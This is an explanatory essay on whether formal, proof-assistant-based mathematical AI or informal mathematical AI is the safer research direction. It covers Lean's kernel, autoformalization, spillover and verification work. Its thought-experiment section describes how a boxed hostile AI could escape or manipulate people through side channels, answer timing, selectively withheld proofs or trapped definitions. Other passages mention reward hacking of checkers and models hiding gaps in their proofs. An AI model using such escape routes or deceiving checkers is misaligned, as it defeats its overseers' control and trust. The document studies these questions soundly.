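# Formal and informal mathematical AI: which is the safer kind of progress to advance?

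## What formal and informal mathematical AI are, and what the comparison asks

Mathematical AI is the branch of AI research that builds systems to solve mathematical problems and prove theorems. Such a system can write an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, the mix of words and symbols that textbooks use, which a person or another AI model then has to read and judge. It can also write the argument as code for a proof assistant, which is software that lets users write definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language and checks every step. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is among the proof assistants that AI researchers use most. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older.

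Formal mathematical AI produces machine-checked proofs, while informal mathematical AI produces natural-language arguments. *Population-Evolve* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls them two "closely related but distinct paths". It places specialised provers, which are models trained mainly to write proofs in a proof assistant, on the formal path, and models that solve competition problems in natural language, many of them general-purpose, on the informal path.

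People who worry about the risks of advanced AI have a reason to care whether research effort goes to formal or informal mathematical AI. The two may differ in how much they speed up AI in general and how much they help people keep AI systems and software safe.

### One theorem, written twice

Take the statement that the sum of two even integers is even. A prose proof, of the kind that the course handout *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even* annotates for students, needs only a few lines:

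> Suppose x and y are even. Then x = 2k for some integer k, and y = 2p for some integer p. Adding them gives x + y = 2(k + p), which is twice an integer. So x + y is even.

A practised reader fills in the rest without noticing: that k and p need different letters because x and y may be different numbers, and that k + p is an integer because both parts are. In Lean the same theorem can look like this, in a version adapted from a tutorial by ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin:

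```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything up to `:= by` is the statement that if two integers a and b are even, then a + b is even. The assumptions that a and b are even are named `ha` and `hb`. The five lines below the statement are tactics, commands that transform what remains to be proved. Lean's mathematical library defines an even number as one equal to r + r for some r, so the first `obtain` line gives an integer s with a = s + s, and the second gives an integer t with b = t + t. After `use s + t`, it remains to prove that a + b = s + t + (s + t). `rw` replaces a and b with their sums, which leaves the identity s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t), and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, proves it.

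Here the two proofs follow almost the same steps. On harder problems they can differ. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a competition. Three natural numbers a, m and c add up to 12, and the task is to show that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. The prose solution rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13. The product is largest when its factors are equal, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 − 13 = 112. The Lean solution uses the fact that none of the numbers can exceed 12 and then has the computer check the cases. Both are correct, but only the prose solution helps a reader see where 112 comes from.

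### What the kernel checks and what it leaves to people

Tactics assemble an object called a proof term, which Lean passes to its kernel, the small part of the system that accepts or rejects each proof. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. A 2026 university lecture, *Introduction to Lean*, explains that Lean is designed this way so that bugs in the tens of thousands of lines of code that help a user find a proof cannot make it accept a false theorem, as long as the kernel is sound. This holds whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

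According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), however, an accepted proof establishes only that one particular formal statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and earlier results. The kernel cannot check whether that statement says what its author meant, a property called faithfulness. Suppose someone had typed `Even (a + a)` by mistake in the theorem above. That statement is true and has a one-line proof, so the kernel would accept the theorem, still named `sum_of_evens`.

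A typo in a short statement is easy to spot, but errors in the definitions behind it are harder to find. A statement about a modern geometric object may rest on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any one changes what the theorem means. Simple concepts can also have more than one formal definition. For example, the official textbook for Lean defines an even number as one of the form 2 × b, while the library uses r + r. A person has to recognize that these definitions are equivalent.

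The axioms a theorem depends on also need checking. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, so a theorem can show the editor's check marks while depending on an earlier result that nobody has proved. A command that lists the theorem's axioms reveals any dependence on `sorry`.

The developers of Lean recommend much more checking for proofs from untrusted sources. They distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the system, and they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Their strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports the proof term, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. The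 developers list what the user must still trust, including that the sandbox is secure, that no bug is common to all the checkers, and that the trusted statement contains no human error. Users of proof assistants have encountered both faulty checkers and formal statements that did not capture the intended meaning.

### Mathlib and autoformalization

The proof above begins by importing Mathlib, the community library that supplies Lean with its definitions and known theorems. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors, with 28 maintainers who decide what goes in. Mathlib is a single library because any part of mathematics may need any other part, and the definitions have to fit together. AI developers also use it as training data, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, says that every AI system for mathematics trains on it.

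The body of formal mathematics is still small compared with the literature in ordinary prose. Autoformalization, the machine translation of natural-language mathematics into a proof assistant's language, is meant to close that gap. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, describes a plan that Christian Szegedy proposed in 2020 while at Google. Researchers would train one model to turn prose into formal code and another to turn the code back into English, and would keep the translations whose English version still matched the original. They would then use the formal text to train a system that proves theorems. By 2026 AI systems had formalised results as substantial as the Green–Tao theorem on prime numbers, which is on Rothgang's list.

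Mistranslation matters more to some users than to others. Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate natural-language mathematics into Lean for AlphaProof, its 2024 prover, and some of the translations changed the meaning of the source. Marblestone points out that these were still good training material, because a checked proof of the wrong theorem is still valid reasoning for a model to imitate. But an engineer who wants to rely on the intended theorem can't use a proof of a different one. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat autoformalization as a specification task, in which a useful translation must both pass the proof assistant and preserve the intended mathematics. Researchers have built models that score how well a formal statement matches its source, but Jiang and colleagues judge that such a score may save reviewers some work and does not establish that the two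 mean the same thing.

### Rewards from a checker, rewards from a grader

Many recent gains in AI mathematics come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the method depends on accurate scores.

In the formal track, the kernel can supply the rewards. An attempt earns 1 if the kernel accepts it as a proof of the given statement and 0 if it does not. This is a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program computes without a person or another model judging the attempt. Marblestone compares it to the rules of Go, which let DeepMind's AlphaGo improve by playing against itself because a program could always determine who had won. AlphaProof applied the idea to Lean. When a problem was too hard, the system generated easier variants and practised on those before working up to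 the harder problem.

No comparably simple check exists for a prose proof. Human graders are few and expensive. Developers can train a model to imitate them, but then the grader's errors become errors in the reward, and the model under training may learn to write flawed arguments that the grader accepts. A middle course is to use problems with numerical answers, so that a program can compare the model's final answer with a key. This is also a verifiable reward, though it involves no proof assistant. Zhang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with the breakthrough in this general kind of training. However, answer-matching can reward a bad argument that reaches the right number, and it can't be used for most theorems because they have no number to compare.

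The kernel's check is a better signal, provided the checking software is sound. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding backdoors, meaning ways to get a certificate without proving anything. De Moura concludes that "the kernel's soundness is AI safety infrastructure".

### Spillover and safety yield

The comparison rests on differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. He proposed that people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus is worth far more if it exists before the virus than if it arrives ten years later. The proposal requires only that effort can change the order in which technologies arrive, not that anyone stop one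 for good.

Applying the idea to mathematical AI requires two quantities. Spillover is the gain in general AI capability from work aimed at mathematics. Safety yield is how much the same work improves people's ability to make or keep AI systems and software safe. By Bostrom's standard, a line of research looks better the more safety yield it brings per unit of spillover. Nobody has units for either quantity, so the comparison has to rest on rougher evidence. Both quantities also count only what would not have happened without the research. If a company would have built the same capability a month later anyway, the research only brought it forward by a month.

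Progress in mathematical AI can spill over into other areas in several ways. A model that learns to prove theorems may become better at programming or planning. A training method invented for proofs may work elsewhere, and success in mathematics may attract money and talent. Some developers count on this spillover. Marblestone reports that Harmonic raised $75 million on the prospect that mathematics would teach AI models to reason better and make fewer things up in other domains, though he calls the extent of such transfer an open question. Harmonic's investors would benefit from it, but Bostrom counts it as a possible downside.

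The formal track's safety yield comes mainly through software. According to the Lean textbook, verifying a program or a network protocol involves describing it in mathematical terms and then proving it correct, which is a form of theorem proving. Amazon already uses Lean to prove properties of Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what, and seL4, the core of an operating system, has security proofs in Isabelle. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, people could demand them for far more software, including software that AI systems write. The informal track may also have a safety yield, since a model that reasons well in prose can perhaps help with AI safety research, most of which nobody has formalised.

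### Five things that "formal progress" can mean

A funder who decides to support formal mathematics could be paying for quite different work, with different spillover and different safety yield.

**Proof search** means finding a proof of a given statement. Specialised provers do this, and they are large language models that their developers train by reinforcement learning, much like general-purpose models, so progress on provers could plausibly spill over to general-purpose models. But some proof search is ordinary programming. `grind`, a Lean tactic by de Moura and Kim Morrison, combines long-established algorithms for reasoning about equations and inequalities, and in one case a single call to it replaced 40 lines of proof. It cannot do general tasks such as writing essays. However, de Moura observes that better tactics give AI provers shorter searches and cleaner training data, so the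 models still benefit somewhat.

**Translation** draws on a model's understanding of language, a general ability. It could also let an engineer state a requirement in English and receive the formal specification needed for verification. It may therefore score high on both quantities.

**Libraries** are infrastructure, open to everyone. Alongside Mathlib, Rothgang lists Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems generate, and de Moura mentions CSLib, which aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. A larger library makes more software verifiable and also gives any developer more text to train on, whatever their purpose.

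Work on **checkers** has the least obvious benefit to general capability. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the original. It can verify all of Mathlib, though it runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original, and because Carneiro wrote it in Lean, he could begin to prove that parts of the kernel are correct. Better checkers make every accepted proof more trustworthy. They might still contribute a little to capability, since a checker without loopholes gives a more accurate reward in training.

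**Tools for reviewing statements** help people check that a formal statement means what they intended, which the kernel cannot verify. Palomar, a registry that Rothgang describes, indexes major formalizations and requires clear main statements and a robust audit. Some checkers can print a statement in raw form, so that custom notation cannot hide its meaning. De Moura thinks AI will write the proofs and the code and even draft the specifications, but that reading a specification and confirming that it matches what one meant "remains the human job". If he is right, improving proof search without improving review would leave people with many certified theorems whose meaning they barely understood.

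### The two claims

The case for advancing formal mathematical AI is that a system that only has to satisfy a kernel can become very strong at proofs while remaining narrow, so progress in it should do comparatively little for AI in general. Its output is worth having even if nobody trusts the system, because the kernel checks each proof, and the same skill applies to proving software correct. On this view, formal progress does a lot for safety and little for general AI, so people who want AI to go well should prefer it to progress in natural-language mathematics.

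The convergence claim is that there is no such choice to make, because formal and informal progress now come from the same models and training methods. General-purpose models write Lean, specialised provers start from general-purpose models and plan in prose, and a model that gets better at either kind of reasoning soon gets better at the other. Supporters can cite a case de Moura reported in March 2026, in which a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompression always recovers the original data. If the claim holds, neither track can advance alone, and money spent on formal mathematics also advances informal mathematics.

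## Thought experiments about an AI that may only output checked proofs

One argument for formal mathematical AI is that a checked proof is useful even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an extreme version of this idea. He asks how tightly people would have to restrict an AI that was far more intelligent than them, and possibly hostile, before they could safely use it. In his dialogue, Alice keeps proposing restrictions and Bob keeps finding ways around them. They arrive at a design that Bob thinks might be safe, but he rejects it as useless.

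### From a question-answering AI to a single bit

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions, which AI safety researchers call an oracle. Bob replies that its designers would still have to give it a stable goal of only answering questions, which is hard to define precisely. He also expects people to need a powerful AI to protect them from other AIs, and thinks an oracle would be worse at this than a "genie", his word for an AI that acts in the world. If people asked the oracle to write the code for a genie, they would gain the genie's power but also face its dangers.

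Alice then stops relying on the system's goals and tries to limit what it could do if those goals were bad.

| Alice's restriction | Danger it addresses | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for answers | Physical action in the world | Activity in the AI's circuits affects the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| Three nested simulations, and no information about the real hardware | Deliberate control of those radio waves | The AI can manipulate the people who read its answers |
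| No information about humans | Manipulation that exploits human weaknesses | The AI may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Answers of only a few bits | Persuasive text | The moment at which an answer arrives also carries information |
| Control over the timing of answers | Signals sent through delays | A few bits seem too little to be of any use |

Alice thinks a few bits from an AI could be very useful if people asked it which of two policies would better protect them from dangerous AI. Bob asks why they should trust the answer, since a hostile AI could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI. Alice had assumed that the AI could not coordinate with AIs that do not exist yet, but Bob thinks it could.

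Her last proposal takes the choice of answer away from the AI. People fix a theorem in advance, stated in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the axioms on which most of mathematics rests. The AI sends a proof to a verifier, which does the job of Lean's kernel. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys it. People never see the proof. Bob agrees that this system might work. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a later essay, explains why. The question already determines the only information that can come out, so the AI can release either that information or nothing.

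However, the AI can still choose to withhold a proof. A 1 means that the theorem is provable, so the AI cannot make anyone believe a false theorem. A 0 means only that no valid proof arrived, perhaps because none exists, the AI failed to find one, or it held one back. In the comments on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, the dialogue's original web version, one reader objected that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. Suppose researchers submit 20 theorems and the AI could prove them all. By choosing which proofs to withhold, it can produce any of about a million patterns of answers, and the pattern may influence which line of research looks promising.

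### Why Bob calls the system useless

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob grants that her box could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but he does not think it would do much for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers worked on the mathematics of that problem, and estimates that the box would have put their field a week or a month ahead over its whole history. "Most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them", he says. By his account, they had rarely known exactly which theorem they wanted to prove without also knowing whether it was true, and even then the uncertainty lasted perhaps seven days.

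So Alice proposes that the AI suggest theorems too. It might outline a tiling agent, an AI design that can build successors without losing its original goals. This alarms Bob, because anyone who adopts the AI's framework also adopts its assumptions about how an agent should make decisions, and a hostile AI could hide a trap in them. He mentions several known traps, including blackmail and Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's choices. The theorem about the framework could be true and its proof valid, because the danger would be in the definitions, and a verifier does not check whether those are safe to adopt. Once the AI can choose what to prove, it again has many ways to influence the people who build the next AI.

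The provability oracle is the standard example for the open problem of relevant limited AI, which is to describe an AI that is restricted enough to be much safer but can still help prevent a catastrophe. The oracle did not seem to qualify, because nobody had stated a plan for saving the world by knowing which theorems are provable. Declaring that humanity should build only provability oracles would not help either. Humanity cannot coordinate on one kind of AI for the indefinite future, and an oracle has no obvious use that would stop others from building something more dangerous.

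This test is much harder to pass than the one used in differential technological development. Bob wants a single system that would resolve the danger, and he dismisses a general advance in mathematics as one more contribution to a big pool. But someone deciding between formal and informal mathematical AI is choosing between contributions to that pool, and can accept all of Bob's reasoning and still prefer one of them. His estimate of a week or a month also matters for that choice. If it was right and still holds, even an excellent prover would improve safety only a little through its contribution to alignment theory.

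Some people have tried to get more information out of the single bit. According to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, knowing whether a problem has a solution is almost as helpful as knowing the solution. A user can ask whether there is a proof whose first symbol is 0, then, if there is, whether one starts with 00, and so on until the whole proof is known. An AI that always tried its best could not influence which proof came out, but one that declined some of the questions could choose among the valid proofs. This method doesn't solve Bob's problem, which was a lack of theorems rather than proofs.

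### Theorem provers as parts of a larger system

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, gave mathematical oracles a more modest role, as components that a larger AI system or a person consults on one subject. Their main example was the computer algebra system, software such as Maple or Mathematica that simplifies expressions, solves equations and computes integrals.

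Computer algebra systems make mistakes that a proof assistant would not accept. For example, a program that simplifies (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 before solving it gets x − 1 = 0 and reports the solution x = 1, although the original expression is undefined there. Sarma and Hay show a commercial-style system making an error of this kind. They also point to the integral of xⁿ, where the general formula, xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), fails at n = −1 and the correct answer is the natural logarithm of x. Proof assistants are sound by design, but in 2017 they were generally weak at algebra.

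A proof assistant and a computer algebra system can therefore prove things together that neither can prove alone. Sarma and Hay cite a proof that n⁵ is at most 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upward, in which the proof assistant Isabelle sets up the induction and Maple expands (x + 1)⁵. If Isabelle accepts Maple's algebra without checking it, the proof is only as reliable as Maple. The alternative is to build the algebra inside the proof assistant, so that every simplification comes with its own proof. Lean's `ring` tactic does this for algebraic identities. Sarma and Hay warn that rebuilding a full computer algebra system this way would mean redoing many hundreds of person-years of work.

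Sarma and Hay see two benefits for safety. A larger AI system could exploit errors in its mathematical component to mislead its users, and a sound component would give it fewer ways to do so. The component could also help prove that other parts of the AI system work correctly. This is a reasonable answer to Bob because neither benefit requires a plan to save the world, but it is a research proposal and gives no measure of how large the benefits would be. Sarma and Hay also expected theorem proving to benefit from machine learning without being replaced by it. The checkers have stayed separate, but general-purpose language models now write many of the proofs, so only the kernel still fits the description of a narrow mathematical oracle.

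### What the sealed box leaves out

A thought experiment can show by reasoning alone that if the verifier is sound and only its one-bit verdict gets out, even a hostile superintelligence cannot pass off a false theorem as a proved one. But it cannot settle the empirical questions of whether people would run a prover under such conditions, how far its methods would spread, and how many useful theorems are waiting for a proof. The dialogue's only evidence on these questions is Bob's recollection of MIRI's work.

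People do not run provers this way, because they want to read the proofs, publish them and build on them. Proofs that go into Mathlib also become training data for new models. A published proof contains far more than one bit. Its author chooses which lemmas to prove, what to name them, which method to use and what to write in the comments, and the kernel accepts any combination that forms a valid proof. The guarantee that Bob accepted therefore does not cover today's machine-written proofs, though this does not make them dangerous.

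The box also contains only one AI. Destroying the verifier with thermite does not destroy the training methods, the code or the experience of the people who built the prover. Those people could publish the methods or use them to train a general-purpose model the following week. A funder therefore cannot judge the spillover from research on a prover by whether the finished prover can be used safely.

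### Does safety research have theorems waiting?

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an undergraduate's essay published after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, disputes Bob's view that researchers in the field would have nothing to ask. The author expected AI to improve especially fast at formal mathematics because the kernel provides a clean training signal. For a short period, AI systems would be able to prove very hard theorems but still be poor at long, open-ended projects. Alignment theorists would then be limited by their supply of good questions, and the author thought they had two or three months to prepare.

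The author proposed that researchers prepare by agreeing on formal definitions of the quantities they study and by each writing a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would lose a week or two deciding what to ask. The author also wanted them to accept only formal proofs, because models of the time tended to hide or play down the gaps when they could not fully solve a problem. The author expected such gaps to become harder to spot as models improved.

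One commenter agreed with the general direction but thought the period could last several years, since there was little evidence that o1 and o3 had improved much outside mathematics and programming. Another asked to see the question bank. The author replied that there wasn't one, because Lean lacked formal definitions for most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria, probabilistic networks and much of computational complexity. The author had started a project to add these definitions but found it too large for one student.

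That answer partly supports Bob, since there was still no list of theorems ready for a prover. But the student knew which objects to ask about and could not express them in Lean. More work on libraries would help the student but not Bob's colleagues, who did not yet know what they wanted to prove.

Other proposals take their theorems from engineering. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes having AI systems prove safety properties of machines and infrastructure. It shares Alice's premise that people can validate a proof whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a similar case for formal methods as scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. There is plenty of software to prove things about, but someone still has to state the right property.

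Lean proofs of simple theorems in alignment theory are easy to obtain. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The paper presents this as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, and its code includes a safety constraint under which an AI avoids catastrophic outcomes. Lean can check what follows from that constraint but not whether any real AI satisfies it, which is the difficult part. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which presents a framework for AI agents that do security work, uses Lean to check its derivations and separately states the further assumptions needed to apply them to a deployed system.

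A more substantial case is *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), by Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, some of whom work at Iliad, a group that supports mathematical research on alignment. The paper studies why training succeeds. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its error, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape. Some functions are very hard to learn by moving downhill, even though a network can represent them. An example is parity, which tells whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Furman and colleagues prove that in a simplified model called a tree tensor network, for any function the model can represent, every valley bottom that satisfies a condition on the size of the parameters is as low as the landscape goes, so these valleys do not trap training at a higher error. The difficulty can come instead from saddle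 points, which are almost flat places where the way down is hard to find.

The researchers chose two main theorems, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the Lean proofs. This exposed one gap in the original argument, which failed when the function to be learned was zero everywhere, and the researchers repaired it. They ran comparator on both theorems and read the formal statements themselves, but did not audit the proofs line by line. They left out a related result because they would first have had to formalise the areas of geometry its proof uses, an obstacle much like the student's. Furman and colleagues also point out that Lean can verify only what follows from a simplified model's assumptions, not whether those assumptions describe real networks, which is an empirical question. Since they already had proofs, the AI contributed greater certainty and one correction. That fits Bob's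 view that finding the theorem is most of the work.

In another case the answer was unknown. Vanessa Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) studies efficient algorithms that predict the next letter of a sequence with few mistakes when the sequence has a short description. One kind of description interleaves smaller pieces, so that abc, AB and 1234 combine to give aA1bB2c. Another kind copies letters from evenly spaced positions to later evenly spaced positions. Kosoy had a predictor that performs well when the copying description is short, and wanted to know whether the same holds for the interleaving description. She proved that, for a sequence of n letters, the shortest copying description is at most about n^(1/3) times as large as the shortest interleaving one, and asked whether this factor could be reduced.

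Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, reports that AI agents found the correct factor, which is about n^(1/4). For a sequence of a trillion letters, this lowers the factor from roughly 10,000 to roughly 1,000, ignoring constants. The result also rules out the approach Kosoy had hoped would work, because a factor that grows this fast is too large to give her predictor a good guarantee on interleaved sequences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the first upper bound of this order, and Anthropic's Claude Opus found the first lower bound to match it. Claude agents then formalised the paper's own results in Lean. Mayer chose the question, redirected the agents between rounds and compared the formal statements of the main theorems with the text.

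In this case, a researcher had asked a precise question that nobody had answered, which Bob said almost never happened. Even his one-bit box would have been useful, since someone could have found the exponent 1/4 by submitting one candidate after another. Still, Kosoy had to invent the two measures before there was anything to prove, and Mayer presents the result as a contribution to sequence prediction, not as an alignment theorem. The agents were general-purpose models that found the constructions, wrote the Lean code, reviewed each other's work and drafted the paper, which made them very different from the strong provers with poor planning that the student had expected.

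## Arguments over whether theorem proving speeds up general AI

### Alex Ray's case and its condition

The student who called for a bank of questions expected AI to become excellent at proofs while staying weak at most other work. Alex Ray, an AI researcher, based a safety argument on a similar expectation. In a few short forum comments, he said he thought a pure theorem prover was more likely to do good and less likely to cause a catastrophe than an AI that could automate science and engineering in general, though he accepted that it would also be less useful.

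Ray expected the benefit to come mostly through computer security. Better provers would make it easier to verify software and cryptographic algorithms, and if verification became common enough, defenders would have a lasting advantage over attackers. He acknowledged that this could sometimes backfire. For example, strong privacy might make it harder to monitor who is developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. On balance he still expected an improvement. Another commenter raised the problem of choosing the right specification, which better provers do little to solve. Ray agreed that verification was not enough alone. He added that he knew of no other way in which good theorem proving would reduce the risk from AI, so his estimate of the safety benefit depends on improvements in computer security.

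Ray acknowledged that research on provers might produce a breakthrough that sped up AGI, but he thought this unlikely because the provers of the time searched for moves under fixed rules, much like AlphaGo and other game-playing systems. He contrasted them with an AI that could read and understand every mathematics paper ever written. If theorem proving moved in that direction, he said, he would no longer think it much better than AI research in general.

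Researchers can test this condition by examining what provers learn from and measuring whether a model that improves in Lean also improves in prose. Later sections test it. AlphaProof, which practised in Lean as AlphaGo practised Go, is closer to the kind of system Ray had in mind than the general-purpose agents that worked on Kosoy's problem. If the condition fails, Ray's reason for preferring formal mathematics no longer holds, but that does not show that formal mathematics is worse than other AI research.

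### No known limit on what a prover could solve

Ray assumed that a pure theorem prover would be limited in what it could do. *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* questions this assumption. Its author could not see how to put bounds on the problems that superhuman mathematical reasoning would solve, and so could not rule out that it would solve the problem of building an agent that pursues goals in the real world. The author still hoped that the newly founded Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics would make mathematics easier to follow, and perhaps make an AI's motivations easier to understand.

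The worry came from the author's view of what language models lacked. In this view, models of the GPT-3 generation mostly reacted to the text in front of them. Written words gave them a kind of memory in which thoughts could develop, but words are imprecise and most of the training text was inconsequential. Mathematical claims are precise, and each result builds on the earlier results it cites. The author therefore thought that a model that learned to predict which conclusions follow from which assumptions would have acquired the mind of a mathematician.

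Not knowing of a limit is weak evidence that none exists, but the argument has some force because many practical problems can be turned into theorems. Suppose an engineer writes an exact description of a warehouse, with its stock, staff and vans. "Some schedule delivers every order by noon" is then a mathematical statement, and one way to prove it is to give the schedule. A strong enough prover could do the planning without having trained on warehouses. The shortage of exact descriptions limits what such a prover could do. Nobody can describe exactly how a rival company will react to a price cut, or how well a new way of training a neural network will work at large scale. People learn such things by observation and experiment, which a prover cannot replace.

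Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of alignment, makes a similar point in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He imagines an AI that can take any statement a human mathematician could settle in ten years and prove or disprove it in a couple of hours. He thinks such an AI could plausibly exist for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s while AI still does worse than people at most white-collar jobs. It would transform mathematics and theoretical physics and help cryptography and software verification, but it would speed up most experimental sciences less, because a lack of proofs is not their main bottleneck.

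One commenter replied that industries might reorganise around such an AI. Some may already be able to describe their products exactly but test them physically, because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. In the commenter's made-up figures, a company that had spent six months and $50,000 on each prototype could try dozens a day for $1,000. The commenter could not name such an industry. If there are many, a pure prover could affect the economy much more than Hilton expects, though this would still be different from a prover becoming a general agent.

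A more serious gap is that Hilton deliberately leaves out the spillover that worries people most, the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Another commenter expected an AI that was very superhuman at tasks that are easy to check to do much of the programming and some of the small experiments that AI research depends on. The commenter guessed that fully automating research engineering might make AI progress three times as fast, but added that this would also require strong performance on some tasks outside formal domains. Hilton and the commenter largely agreed that mathematics could come first, but disagreed about how long AI research would take to follow.

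A contributor to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* takes the opposite view from Ray, claiming that "good" theorem proving is "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". On this view, nobody can build a strong prover without first building most of a general intelligence. The claim is hard to test because the contributor excludes "bad" theorem proving, so anyone can dismiss a narrow prover as bad. If the claim is right, funders cannot get a prover that is both strong and narrow.

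### What the link between proofs and programs implies

Another argument for large spillover appeals to the Curry-Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. A type describes what kind of data something is, such as a whole number or a list of words. In Lean the correspondence is visible in the code:

```lean
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
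  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

def swap_pair (A B : Type) : A × B → B × A :=
  fun p => ⟨p.2, p.1⟩
```

The first item is the theorem that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The second is a program that takes a pair of values and returns them in the opposite order. Their second lines are identical except for the variable name. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and Lean's kernel checks the proof by checking types.

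One commenter on Hilton's post concluded from this that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, at least if the mathematician worked constructively and the programmer used a functional language. Others go further and see no gap between solving mathematics problems and writing an AI.

The correspondence implies that an AI that writes Lean proofs is writing programs of a certain kind, and that one checker can serve for both, but not that the programs people want are as easy to find as the proofs mathematicians want. For example, the ordinary type of a function that sorts a list of numbers specifies only that it takes a list and returns a list, so a function that always returns the empty list has the same type. To rule out that function, somebody has to add to the type that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Even then,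 the type does not require the program to be fast. For many useful programs, including those that train neural networks, nobody knows how to write a type that captures what makes the program good.

The qualification about constructive mathematics also matters because a constructive proof that an object exists contains a method for finding it. Mathematicians often prove existence in other ways, for instance by showing that the object's absence would lead to a contradiction, and Mathlib accepts such proofs. A prover that excels at this style of mathematics may produce no usable algorithms. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of the paper in which he set out his translation plan, Szegedy (2019) calls the correspondence between proofs and programs much less practical than another similarity. In his view, the tactic scripts people write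 in proof assistants are themselves programs, and resemble everyday programming far more closely.

Experiments on verifying programs show that we can infer little about skill from the correspondence. In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested AI provers on verification conditions, the logical statements that a verification tool derives from a program and its specification. Proving all of them establishes that the program is correct. The benchmark contains 600 conditions, half from C code in real projects, including the Linux kernel, and half from small programs with difficult algorithms. To make the statements harder to prove, the researchers deleted hints that human engineers had written for the proof software.

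The best specialised prover proved 2.08 per cent of the statements with one attempt at each, and OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini proved 1.19 per cent. A conventional combination of five automated provers, none of them a language model, proved 22 per cent, but the researchers had chosen the problems so that it would prove between 20 and 25 per cent. A kernel can check proofs of these statements just as it can check proofs of olympiad problems in Lean, yet models that did well on competition mathematics failed at almost all of them.

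*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) suggests some reasons. Almost no text explains in ordinary language how to prove that a program meets its specification, so models have little to learn from. Each program has its own definitions, and no library has lemmas about them. Proofs about programs also need different tactics, which models trained mainly on mathematics often misuse.

These scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. o4-mini dates from 2025, and at least one later system could verify a substantial program, since a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib for de Moura and proved a property of the result. Transfer from proofs to programs depends on the model and its training and does not follow from logic, so researchers have to measure it.

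### Szegedy's path through all of mathematics

Ray hoped that theorem proving would not turn into reading the whole mathematical literature, but Szegedy proposed that it should. In the published version of his paper, Szegedy (2020) calls autoformalization a promising path to general-purpose reasoning in all of mathematics and computer science. He was bolder in the 2019 draft, where he predicted that machines will surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and that the best chance of achieving this is to build a superhuman mathematician first.

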